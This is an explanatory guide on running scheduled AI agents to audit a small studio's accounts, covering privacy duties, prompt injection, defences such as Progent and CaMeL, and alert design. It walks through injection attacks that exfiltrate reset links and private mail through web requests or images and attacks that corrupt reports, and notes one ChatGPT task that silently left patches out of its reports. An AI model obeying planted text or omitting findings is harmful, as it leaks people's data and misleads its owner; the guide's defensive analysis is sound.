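As a working rule, "is this fact necessary for the task?" is simpler than a question based on contextual integrity and does nearly as well. When Wang and Zhang built the simpler question into their checker, agents leaked in 19.7% of tasks, compared with 17.8% for the contextual integrity question. When the checker blocked only details that identify someone else, agents leaked in 26.5% of tasks.

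The law also gives correspondents a stake. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, a five-person studio has most of the same basic duties as a large company. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, which would normally cover someone who checks her private email but not the studio. Because the studio decides why and how to use the data, it is the "controller". An AI company that handles data on its behalf is normally its "processor". For the agent, the studio's main duties are to:

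- have a lawful basis, which for a security check is probably its legitimate interests, weighed against those of the people concerned;
- use only the data the check needs, and delete it when the need ends;
- tell clients and staff, usually in a privacy notice, what it does with their data and what kinds of company receive it;
- have a data-processing contract with the AI company, and legal safeguards if the data leaves the EU or UK;
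- keep the data secure, and report a breach that puts people at risk;
- answer people who ask to see or erase their data.

The contract is a good reason to use a business plan, because consumer plans often don't include one. Staff also need to know that the agent checks Google's logs, which record their sign-ins and file activity.

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, and California's applies mainly to businesses with more revenue or much more personal data than a small studio has. A client's confidentiality clause may be stricter than privacy law, since it can forbid sharing drafts with any outside company.

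### Where the copies end up

When an agent reads the name of the Halden file, it may leave copies of the name in the program's log, its own run history and memory, the AI company's servers and the alert. Revoking the token does not delete these copies.

OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that disconnecting an app doesn't automatically delete existing chats, saved files or memories. If an administrator has set up syncing, ChatGPT can index selected content in advance, and the sync can continue for other users after one disconnects. Some Enterprise and Edu workspaces also keep records of app activity, which can include the request and information from the reply. ChatGPT may also share relevant parts of a conversation, and existing memories, with the app it is using.

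Saved data is harder to delete from OpenAI's dots. Search Engine Journal reported at the end of September that disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved, and that users cannot view or edit individual memories. In December, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* still found no way to delete individual memories. Resetting the dot deletes its memories, conversations and scheduled tasks. If the client asked the studio to erase what it held about her surgery, the owner might have to reset the dot and set up all the checks again. The owner should keep a copy of the task instructions outside the product, and use something other than a dot for checks that read content.

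By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on content from business workspaces or its API, while on personal plans this depends on a setting. A company can still store messages it doesn't train on. DeleteMe, a privacy company, says that OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days. Before choosing a product, the owner should find out how long it keeps run histories and whether she can shorten that period.

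The studio should also delete its own logs after a set period. To investigate a problem, the owner needs to know when each check ran, how many records it examined and which rule triggered an alert. She rarely needs every file name, so the program can leave most names out of its log and delete the rest after a few months.

The alert is the copy of this information most likely to reach the wrong person, because it may appear on a locked phone or in a chat that the whole studio reads. "One client file is public" is enough to get the owner's attention, and she can sign in to see the file's name and close the link.

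## What harm can an agent do with read-only access?

A read-only token prevents the studio's agent from deleting mail or changing settings, but it doesn't control where information goes once the agent has read it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, warns that reading sensitive data may not change a system, but a disclosure cannot always be undone. For example, if the agent reveals a client's merger to a stranger, the owner can't reverse that the way she could restore a deleted file from a backup.

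A read-only agent can expose the reset links and login codes that open other accounts, pass private data to outsiders, or mislead the owner with a false report. Any of these could happen by accident, but they are more likely when an attacker is trying to cause them. The attacker needs only a way to get the model to read text they supply.

### How an outsider can instruct the agent

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives its owner's instructions and the emails it has fetched as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which parts came from someone entitled to instruct it (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

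The attacker needs no password. Anyone can email the studio, and the maker of an app chooses the name that appears in Google's log.

Someone watching the agent might notice it opening an unfamiliar website while checking forwarding rules and stop it, but nobody is watching a scheduled audit at five on a Monday morning. The result may not reveal the attack either. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that summarises a user's mail and posts the summary where she wanted it, but also sends her inbox to a stranger because one email contained instructions to do so. Since she gets the summary she asked for, she has no reason to look further.

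### Reset links and login codes

Most online services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, and anyone who can read that email can choose the new password. A token for reading the studio's mail may therefore give access to the domain registrar, the payments account and the cloud host, although none of them is in its list of scopes. Someone who steals the token can request and read the reset links without involving the agent.

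An attacker who uses prompt injection to steal a password-reset link has to make the agent pass it on. Willison gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. A read-only token would block both steps, because forwarding requires permission to send and deleting requires permission to change the mailbox. The agent could still pass on the link another way, such as in a web request.

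The risk also depends on when the agent reads mail, because login codes usually expire within minutes and reset links within hours or days. An agent that reads mail once a week gives an attacker little chance of getting one in time. A task that starts whenever mail arrives is much riskier, because an attacker can request a reset and then send an email that triggers the agent. A sender filter makes this harder.

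The safest agent has no access to the mail, which is another reason to run the forwarding check from the administrator's log. The gmail.metadata scope would hide reset links, but not a login code in the subject line. The owner can also register her most important accounts to a separate mailbox that no agent can read. An authenticator app or passkey also helps if the service still asks for it after a password reset.

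### How data leaves

A web address can contain almost any text after the name of the site, and whoever runs the site can read that text in the server's log. So an agent can send a message by opening a page, even if the tool's maker describes it as a tool for reading the web. If the agent's reply includes an image stored on an attacker's server, the app that displays the reply may fetch the image automatically, which sends the attacker any text in the image's address. A link does the same when somebody clicks it.

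The alert is a reply of this kind. Even if it goes only to the owner, it could leak a client's name through an image her email program loads or a link she follows to find out what is wrong.

In September 2025 the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research tool. The user had connected the tool to Gmail, and an email with hidden instructions led it to gather personal details from other messages and send them out in a web request. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so nothing unusual happened on the user's computer. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before publication.

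Connected programming tools have leaked data in the same way. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a demonstration by PromptArmor researchers against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. They hid instructions on a web page in one-pixel-high text. Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's files, and sent them out by opening a malicious site.

Willison lists similar attacks on more than a dozen products between April 2023 and June 2025. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let the data out. The models could presumably still fall for the planted text. A vendor can close channels in its own product, but not in a set of connectors that the owner has combined herself. Sometimes a single connector is enough to leak data. One for GitHub could read public reports that anybody can file, read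 private code, and publish what it found.

### False reports

An attacker can also do harm without extracting any data. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that corrupt the result of a task instead of giving the agent a new one. In one of its 90 cases, a company asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on its order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence cites a nonexistent refund policy and claims $1,074.99. The agent still does its assigned task, but may refund the wrong amount.

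Without any defence, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average across five models, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. False rules succeeded in 21.2% of runs and plain instructions in 15.0%. One defence, which deletes suspicious passages before the agent reads them, cut the success rate of plain instructions to 2.4% but left that of false statements about the current situation at 12.1%. False statements are harder to detect than orders because they look much like true ones.

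Zhang and colleagues argue that a planted statement counts as prompt injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority over. This test is useful for the studio's check on new apps. An app's maker has the authority to choose its name but not to declare that the studio has approved it. If the name implies approval and the model treats the app as approved, the owner gets no alert. With alert-only reporting, an attacker only has to prevent that one message. An ordinary program could instead compare each app's ID with a list of approved apps, so the model would not have to decide which apps are approved.

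### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text in the untrusted content that tricks the agent into sending him private data. The owner can prevent this attack by removing any one of the three.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

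- A: it handles input that may be untrustworthy.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta says that an agent that needs all three should not work on its own, and that a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions. It concedes that human approval may be disruptive or ineffective for background jobs. The owner should therefore limit an unattended run to two.

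Willison's and Meta's rules differ on agents that can make changes. An agent that reads mail from outsiders and can rewrite filters, but cannot send data out, would pass Willison's test and fail Meta's.

The table shows how both rules apply to the studio's checks if web access is off except for the domain lookup. The forwarding check appears twice.

| Check | A: text outsiders can write | B: private data | C: a way out, or power to change | Result |
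|---|---|---|---|---|
| New forwarding, through a Gmail connector that can reply | Every incoming email | The whole mailbox | Replies to anyone | Breaks both rules |
| New forwarding, from the administrator's log | The forwarding address | Staff sign-ins and activity | Alert to the owner only | Passes |
| New third-party apps | App names | Staff sign-ins and activity | Alert to the owner only | Passes |
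| Publicly shared files | Names of files that outsiders created | File names and sharing settings | Alert to the owner only | Passes |
| New administrators, or disabled two-factor login | Very little | Staff profiles | Alert to the owner only | Passes |
| Unusual bills | Very little | Invoices and usage | Alert to the owner only | Passes |
| Expiring domains | The registry's reply | None | A web request | Passes |
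| Failed backups, from the host's list | Very little | Names and dates of backups | Alert to the owner only | Passes |

A new user would probably set up the forwarding check in a way that breaks both rules. The obvious way to start is to connect Gmail to an assistant and ask it to look for forwarding rules, which gives the assistant strangers' emails, private mail and the ability to reply, all together.

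An alert sent only to the owner does not count as outside communication here, because Meta accepts messages to trusted recipients. That holds only if the alert contains no links or remote images.

Turning on web access would make six of the seven passing checks fail, since web pages are untrusted content and every request can send data out. The domain check handles nothing private, so it would still pass. But it should not share a run with the others, because its lookup would give them a way to send data out, which they currently lack.

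The Rule of Two also helps in choosing between two Gmail scopes for the forwarding check. The gmail.readonly scope gives the agent properties A and B. The gmail.settings.basic scope gives it B and C, and exposes it to very little text from outsiders. Either scope satisfies the rule, but a token with both would break it.

A check can pass Meta's rule and still be unsafe. Meta says the rule doesn't cover the agent's mistakes or misinformation in its answers, so the app check could pass and still miss an app with a misleading name.

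### Defences and their costs

Switching off web access during the run is the easiest defence for a weekly audit. The agent then can't look up the maker of an unfamiliar app, and the domain lookup has to move to a separate task. The owner should also remove any connector that can post or send, because a message in a shared Slack channel can leak data just as a web request can.

The owner should set the recipient in the program that sends the alert, where the model can't change the address. If she goes on holiday, the alert will go unread until she returns, so she may want to add a second recipient.

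The program should build the alert from fixed fields, such as the name of the check, a row number and a date. It should send plain text and reject any value that doesn't fit its field. The alert then can't contain a link or a stolen login code, but it also explains little.

Some checks need a model to read text written by outsiders. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent for such work. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper bases its case on how the designs work and does not measure attacks.

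One pattern splits the work between a model that has tools but never sees outside text and a second model that reads the text but has no tools. An ordinary program passes the second model's answers to the first in a restricted form. If the studio checks email notices for failed backups, the second model could read one message at a time and answer only yes or no to whether that message reports a failure. A malicious message could then cause a wrong answer about itself but could not affect how the agent treats the other messages.

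The pattern gives less protection when the second model writes free text, because a planted instruction can influence what it writes. If that model drafted the alert, the attacker could use it to send the owner a message. Some jobs are also poorly suited to this split, because the model with the tools may struggle to plan around documents it can't see.

In another pattern, the agent fixes its list of steps before it reads anything from outside. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that planted text then cannot add a step but can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. An agent that has planned to summarise a report and email it to the chief executive will still do only that, but the email will contain the attacker's text. An agent with a fixed plan can't adapt to what it finds, but this hardly matters to the studio, because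 its checks follow the same steps every Monday.

### Rules outside the model

A separate program can intercept every request the agent sends to its tools and check it against written rules. Several research groups have tested such programs, with very different results.

Progent, a program by Shi and colleagues, limits which tools an agent may use and how it may use them. For example, a rule can allow the agent to message only one named person. An AI model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary software enforces them. The model can propose looser rules during the task, but they need approval. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second set, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and to zero when people added to the rules.

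*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a program that blocks paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tools. It relies on labels for how trustworthy each tool's output is and how much damage the tool could do. SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but its results depend on correct labels. It also sometimes blocks legitimate tasks, as when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record a user's health data.

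In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a program that checks replies as well as requests, so it can remove private fields before the model sees them. They tested four models on simulated versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A run failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

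CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and accepts important details, such as a recipient or an amount, only from trusted sources. Zhang and colleagues tested CaMeL and Progent against their false-report attacks.

| Defence and test | Attacks or failures, without and with the defence | Usefulness, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
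| Progent against corrupted tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 17.0% and 15.4% | 95.3% and 74.9% of tasks completed |
| CaMeL against corrupted tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 17.0% and 1.3% | 95.3% and 13.3% of tasks completed |
| SEAgent on AgentDojo (Ji and colleagues) | 39.14% and 0% | 72.97% and 68.29% of tool calls correct, on a separate test |
| Checks on requests and replies (Millstone and colleagues) | 57.6% and 0.2% | 79.1% and 60.9% of tasks fulfilled |

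The rows can't be compared with one another because each test counts failure differently. The two results for Progent are the most informative. Most attacks in AgentDojo need a tool or recipient that the task does not, so a rule can block them. But the corrupted tasks use the right tool with a wrong value. The studio's agent has to be able to send alerts, and a rule that allows alerts can't check whether they are true. External rules are therefore much better at preventing leaks than at preventing false reports.

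CaMeL stopped the corrupted tasks, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues wrote its rules for this test themselves, and many of their tasks depend on details the agent finds along the way. CaMeL might block less legitimate work on a job whose details the owner knows in advance, such as a weekly audit.

Millstone and colleagues report a fall in completed tasks, which is partly deliberate because 12 of their 71 tasks asked for something the rules were meant to refuse or hold for approval. They work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a version of the system, so an independent test would be welcome. For comparison, they also tested adding data-handling rules to the prompt. This cut exact disclosures in the agents' answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% before.

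Removing a field did not always keep its contents secret. Four answers included a protected email address that the agent had worked out from a person's name and the organisation's usual format. In another run, an agent learned about hidden addresses by asking how many matched each of a series of searches.

These defences may also not work for other kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent for agents that type commands directly into a computer, and found that neither clearly reduced successful attacks. This finding covers only the adapted versions, but it gives an owner who runs such an agent on her own machine a reason not to assume that the AgentDojo results apply to it.

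### How well current models resist

AI companies report on prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a test by Gray Swan, an outside company. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for the versions that followed, reports further improvement against attacks in outside material. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as relatively weak in one respect, its tendency to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. An attacker can easily include such a claim in planted text.

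TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model had low failure rates when attacks came directly through the chat, but higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. Attacks would reach a scheduled agent in the second way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its alignment section that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

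Results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written attacks on four models succeeded in 79.05% or 90.55% of cases on average, depending on whether the agent planned its steps first. More capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they followed complex instructions better. These rates are probably too high for newer models, which have had more training against such attacks.

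An attacker can also try repeatedly. If one planted email in 200 worked on a model, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison makes a similar complaint about security products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

The owner can test her own setup. She could create a public file whose name includes an instruction to add a particular word to the alert, then run the check. If the word appears in the alert, the model followed the instruction and the alert's fields are not really fixed. She could then tell the agent to open a page on the studio's own website, with a made-up word in the address, and search the site's log for that word. If the log contains it, the agent still has a way to send data out.

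## How does an agent report only what has changed?

To report a change, an agent needs a snapshot of the account from an earlier run. The snapshot is better kept in a file than in the model's memory, which may start empty on each run or lose details to compaction. An ordinary program can then compare two snapshots exactly.

### The seven steps

Suppose the studio checks its third-party apps every morning at five. Each step of the check has a typical fault.

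1. Fetch the current list. Services often return long lists in pages, so a program that stops after the first page will treat the remaining apps as removed. A failed request can also look like an empty list, and the next successful run would then report every app as new.
2. Put the list into a standard form. The program sorts the entries, uses ID numbers instead of names, and drops details such as the time of last use. Otherwise a reordered list looks like a change. But if it drops too much, such as the permissions, it won't notice when an app gains access to somebody's mail.
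3. Compare it with the last snapshot. The first run has nothing to compare with, so the program accepts whatever it finds as normal, including an app that an intruder connected last month. The owner has to go through the first list by hand.
4. Apply the alert rule. A rule that looks only at the latest change can miss a slow one. If the cloud bill rises by 4% a week, it never triggers an alert for a weekly rise of 20%, yet it nearly triples in six months. The program should also compare each bill with a fixed amount.
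5. Suppress repeats. The program leaves out anything it has reported recently. If it remembers only the app, it will also suppress the news that the same app has gained another permission.
6. Send the alert. The message may fail because the chat service is down or the owner's address has changed, so the program should at least confirm that the service accepted it.
7. Save the new snapshot. If the program saves before it sends and the sending fails, the next run finds the new app already in the snapshot and reports nothing. If it sends first and crashes before saving, the owner may get the same alert twice, which is a much smaller problem.

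In outline, the program looks like this:

```
old      = load the last snapshot
reported = load the alerts sent in the past 7 days

reply = fetch the app list
if reply is incomplete:
    report a failed check and stop

new    = standard_form(reply)    # a set of (person, app ID, permission)
added  = new − old
alerts = items in added that meet the alert rule and are not in reported

if alerts is not empty:
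    send(alerts)
    if the message service did not accept them:
        stop                     # keep the old snapshot and try again

save new as the snapshot, and add alerts to reported
```

The subtraction keeps the items that are in the new set but not the old one. Suppose the owner's rule is to report any app or permission she has not approved. The table shows whether each item appeared in Monday's snapshot and in Tuesday's reply from Google.

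| Person, app and permission | Place on Monday | Place on Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, audit agent (A17), read logs | 1 | 4 | No change |
| Priya, font library (B02), read chosen files | 2 | 5 | No change |
| Tom, booking tool (C40), read calendar | 3 | 2 | No change |
| Tom, booking tool (C40), edit calendar | 4 | 1 | No change |
| Priya, font library (B02), read all files | Absent | 6 | Alert: more access |
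| Priya, PDF helper (D88), read mail | Absent | 3 | Alert: new app |

A line-by-line comparison would have reported all six lines as different, because none of the first four kept its place. Comparing the lists as sets shows only the two real changes.

If nothing else changes by Wednesday, the program sends nothing, even if the owner never read Tuesday's message. By then, the PDF helper is part of the snapshot, so it looks normal. The program should therefore keep a separate list of unresolved alerts and remind her once a week until she approves or removes the app.

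The seven-day rule matters when an item disappears and then returns, for instance because Google leaves an app out of one reply. Apps the owner has removed should be an exception. If the PDF helper returns two days after she disconnected it, she needs to know at once, so marking an alert as fixed should also delete it from the "reported" list.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

Suppose a check runs every T hours and a change happens at a random moment. If the change lasts, the next check finds it after T/2 hours on average and T hours at most. If it lasts only d hours, and d is less than T, the chance that a check runs in time to catch it is d/T.

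An intruder might add a forwarding rule for two hours, long enough to collect some password-reset links, and then remove it. A daily check would have about an 8% chance (2/24) of catching the rule.

| Time between checks | Average delay for a lasting change | Chance of catching a two-hour change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 33% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 8% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 1% |

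These chances assume that the intruder's timing is unrelated to the schedule. An intruder who has read the studio's mail for a month may know that the check runs at five, and can add the rule at six. Running the check at a different time each day makes it harder to avoid.

Checking more often takes little compute when an ordinary program runs the checks, and more when each check starts a model. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes SentinelStep, a tool that varies how often an agent checks. This should work well for tracking a parcel, because the agent can check more often as the delivery date approaches. But a new forwarding rule can appear without warning, so the studio has little basis for varying the interval.

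### Snapshots and event logs

A log can reveal the two-hour rule even after it is gone, because adding the rule leaves an entry. *Audit and Restrict Mailbox Permissions* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that intruders may undo changes to mailbox permissions in Microsoft Exchange to cover their tracks. A snapshot taken afterwards would match the earlier one, but the log would contain the command that made the change and perhaps the one that undid it.

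This works only if the intruder can't edit the log. According to Google's *Data retention and lag times*, administrators cannot delete log data or change how long it stays available, so even someone who took over the owner's account couldn't erase the entry that way. Google keeps most of these logs for six months, which is long enough for a daily check but may be too short for investigating an old break-in. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* says customers can share the logs with Google Cloud, which can store and monitor them.

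Log entries don't all appear immediately. Google lists a lag of a couple of minutes for Drive and administrator events, tens of minutes for user-account events and a couple of hours for app authorisations. With that lag, a daily check of the log would find a new app after about 14 hours on average instead of 12. The summary reports in Google's admin console are slower. Those on external apps and two-factor enrolment lag by one to three days, so they are a poor source for alerts.

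The lag can also make the program miss an event permanently. Suppose somebody connects an app at 4:30 on Monday morning and the entry appears at 6:30. Monday's check runs at 5:00, before the entry exists. If Tuesday's check covers only events since 5:00 on Monday, it misses the entry too, because the entry is timestamped 4:30. Each search should therefore cover events starting a day or so before the previous run, and the program should discard entries it has already processed.

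Even a careful search of the log can miss a change, because Google says that in rare cases it may not report an event. A snapshot would still show the new app if it remained connected, along with anything left from before the log began. The log gives the time and account for the changes it records, including short-lived ones that a snapshot can miss, so the studio should use both where it can.

The two methods for the app check also need different permissions. Google's method for listing the apps a person has connected requires a scope that also allows disconnecting them, while reading the log requires only admin.reports.audit.readonly. The program can work from the log alone by starting with the list the owner reviewed by hand, adding each app that somebody authorises and removing each one that somebody revokes. A missing log entry would make this list wrong, so the owner should compare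 it with the list in Google's admin console at her quarterly review.

According to Google's *OAuth log events*, log entries usually include the app, the person, the permissions and an internet address. Another field shows whether an AI agent performed the action, though the field for the agent's product so far supports only Google's Workspace Studio.

### What a model adds

None of the seven steps needs a model, and a model may do the comparison worse. *AbsenceBench* (2025) concluded that models had trouble listing what was missing when given an original document and a copy with parts removed. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result alone is weak evidence about current products.

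*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) explains why some comparisons are harder than others. If two lists of 40 apps are in the same order, a reader can compare them line by line, making about 40 comparisons. If the lists are shuffled, finding the unmatched apps may take up to 1,600 comparisons, because any app on one list could match any app on the other. Singhal and colleagues trained a small model on 22 tasks. When they made the text 16 times longer, the model's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks where the work grows in proportion to the length, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks where it grows faster.

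Models from the largest AI companies would probably do much better, and a list of 40 apps is short. But a program can look up each app by its ID and get the right answer every time, at almost no cost, so there is no reason to accept even a small error rate.

Comparing screenshots is even less reliable. In *WordInferBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 looked at images of 280 pairs of Word documents and chose the differences from a list of 81 possibilities. It usually noticed changes in colour or bold type but often missed changes in line spacing, fonts and shadows. An agent that checks settings through a browser might also miss a change to a small tick box, so the studio should use the service's data instead wherever it can.

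Combining text comparison with a model's judgment can work better than using a model alone. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 monitoring tasks across ten simulated websites. One version of the agent chose how long to wait before checking the page again. The other used a tool that compared the page's text with a starting snapshot, dropped changes the model had already seen, and had the model judge whether the rest met the user's condition.

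| GPT-5.4's results | Pausing and looking again | Comparing in code first |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks completed | 68% | 75% |
| Tasks where the event never happened | 70% | 95% |
| Tasks where the agent only had to watch | 76% | 92% |
| Tasks where the agent had to open items or act | 60% | 50% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |

The second row is closest to the studio's usual week. An agent passed those tasks by continuing to wait, but the pausing version sometimes gave up early even though it recognised that the event had not happened. When Maldaner and colleagues extended the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the median cost of pausing rose to $4.65, against $0.48 for comparing in code.

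Comparing in code did worse when the agent had to open items or act, perhaps because the tool watched a single page and some of the changes were inside a message or a calendar entry. The studio's program avoids this by requesting the complete list. The two weaker models in the test succeeded about equally often with or without the tool, though they too cost less with it. The conditions generally stayed true once met, so the test doesn't show how either version would handle a forwarding rule that disappears after two hours.

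The model is most useful after a program has done the comparison. The program can establish that app D88, a PDF tool, is new and can read Priya's mail, but not whether the app needs that access. A model can explain the permission in plain language, point out that a similar app works with fewer permissions, and suggest whether the matter can wait until Monday.

A model that judges which changes are important may leave some out of its reports. Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks* describes a task that monitored a software project for security updates. It sent nothing for several days, then reported a major patch on the fifth day. When the reporter asked about the wait, ChatGPT said the earlier patches were too minor to report. If that explanation is accurate, leaving them out may have been the right decision. But with no messages to suggest otherwise, the reporter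 had assumed there were no earlier patches.

For security settings, the written rule should determine whether the owner gets a message, and the model should set only the message's urgency. If the owner wants fewer interruptions, the program can put the less urgent changes in a weekly list instead of discarding them.

### The case for using no agent

Google, Microsoft and AWS monitor their own services and can email a customer when something happens. These alerts don't require the customer to give an outside program an access token, and they send no data to another AI company. They follow fixed rules, so they aren't vulnerable to prompt injection. The provider can also detect an event sooner than an outside program that polls for changes. A critic could fairly say that the studio should use these alerts instead of the agent.

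In Google Workspace, the owner can turn a log search into a reporting rule that alerts her when a matching event occurs. Such a rule would notify her of new forwarding, which Google doesn't do by default. Google also has ready-made alerts for events such as a new administrator. In AWS, a budget alert can email her when actual or forecast spending passes a limit, another service detects unusual spending, and the backup service can report failed jobs.

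Microsoft 365 has a built-in alert for the studio's first check, which is on by default. According to Microsoft's *Alert policies*, it covers only inbox rules created in Outlook on the web or with an administrator's command tool, so it would apparently miss a rule made in the desktop program. Microsoft lists the alert for enterprise and government plans, so a five-person firm on a business plan may not have it.

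Microsoft has also lowered this alert's severity from "Low" to "Informational" and raised that of the suspicious forwarding alert from "Medium" to "High". The lower rating is reasonable for a company where people create forwarding rules every day. In a studio that adds one every few years, any new rule is worth checking, and an owner who filters out informational alerts would miss it.

Some alerts depend on what the provider considers normal. Microsoft takes up to seven days to learn the usual rate of an activity before it can alert on unusual activity, and it sends none of these alerts during that time. If an intruder is already active that week, the learned rate may include the intruder's activity. The same problem arises when an agent takes its first snapshot of an account that is already compromised. Microsoft is also withdrawing its alert for unusual volumes of external file sharing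 because customers complained of false positives.

Google doesn't let reporting rules filter by scope, so the owner can't limit alerts to apps that read mail. More advanced rules, which can also take action, require a more expensive edition. An alert for every new app is probably manageable in a five-person studio.

The alerts also miss some problems because they respond to events instead of checking the current state. A sharing alert isn't triggered by a file that a designer made public last year. A failed-backup notice arrives only if a backup starts and fails, so there is no notice if somebody has deleted the backup job.

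| Check | Built-in alert to switch on | What a scheduled check adds |
|---|---|---|
| New forwarding | Google reporting rule for forwarding outside the domain | Rules that were already there; possibly filters |
| New third-party apps | Google reporting rule for app authorisations | Which permissions matter |
| Publicly shared files | Google reporting rule for changes in sharing | Files that were already public; exceptions such as the portfolio |
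| New administrators, or disabled two-factor login | Google alerts for both events | Staff who never turned two-factor login on |
| Unusual bills | The cloud host's budget alert | Slow growth |
| Expiring domains or failed backups | Notices from the registrar and the host | Notices sent to an old address; deleted backup jobs |

Built-in account alerts take an afternoon to set up and cover much of what an owner needs to watch, so they are a sensible first line of defence. Somebody still has to look for problems that predate the alerts and read notices from several companies that define urgency differently. A scheduled program can do most of that, so the main reasons to add a model are to handle the few checks that need judgement and to explain the results.

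### How current products stay quiet

ChatGPT's monitoring tasks keep information from previous runs and, according to OpenAI, can stop when they reach a defined end condition. That is useful for tracking a parcel, but the studio's audit should have no end condition, because it could then stop after reporting the first new app. OpenAI doesn't explain how a task stores information from earlier runs or whether code makes the comparison, so an owner who needs an exact answer should keep her own snapshot.

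A ChatGPT task that starts on an event has three parts. The trigger is the event, such as a new Gmail message from a certain sender. The condition limits which of these events start the task, and the prompt contains the model's instructions.

Whether the trigger or the prompt filters the emails affects privacy and cost as well as the number of alerts. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a reporter let every incoming email start a run and relied on the prompt to select the ones that needed action. He got three alerts in an afternoon. One, about an email from his bank, needed no reply, and he later found two emails that he might have liked to see sooner. That is a decent result for a short trial, but the model had to process all his incoming mail. If he had limited the trigger to a few senders, messages from anyone else would not have started a run.

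OpenClaw's heartbeat, its periodic check, runs every 30 minutes by default, or hourly with some Anthropic logins. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the model receives a prompt and a short checklist if the owner has written one. When nothing needs attention, the model answers with a fixed code that means "no reply", and OpenClaw sends nothing. The model can instead call a reporting tool and set its "notify" field to true or false, which overrides anything it writes. That seems safer than relying on the exact wording of an answer.

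For example, OpenClaw still accepts an older version of the silent code at the start or end of a reply, and drops the whole reply if the remaining text is 300 characters or fewer. A warning such as "New forwarding rule on the owner's mailbox" is far below that limit, so if a model mistakenly added the old code, the owner would never see the warning. Anyone with custom instructions from an earlier version should replace the old code in them.

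If a chat channel isn't ready to receive an alert, OpenClaw waits a minute and runs the check again instead of resending the original message. If the first run already saved its snapshot, the second may find nothing new, and the alert is lost. The owner can prevent this by having the check save its snapshot only after delivery, as in the outline above. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats* describes a similar silent reply in another agent, Hermes, and cautions that Hermes's count of runs doesn't prove that a message went out.

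### What a good alert contains

"Unusual activity detected in your account" tells the owner to worry but not what to do. A good alert says what changed, when, how the program knows, how urgent it is and what to do next. Tuesday's message about the PDF helper could read like this:

| Part | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | A new app, ID D88, can read Priya's mail. | The comparison |
| When | Monday 30 November, 16:20. | Google's log |
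| Evidence | Google's log shows that Priya's account authorised it. It is not on your approved list. | The log and the list |
| Urgency | Today. | The owner's rule for apps that read mail |
| Next step | Ask Priya whether she connected it. If not, remove it in Google's admin console. | Text the owner wrote in advance |

A snapshot alone would have shown only that the change happened between Monday's check and Tuesday's. The exact time helps because Priya is more likely to remember what she was doing at 16:20.

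To guard against planted text, the message gives the app's ID instead of its name and contains no links. A model can help by choosing from a few prepared urgency levels and explanations.

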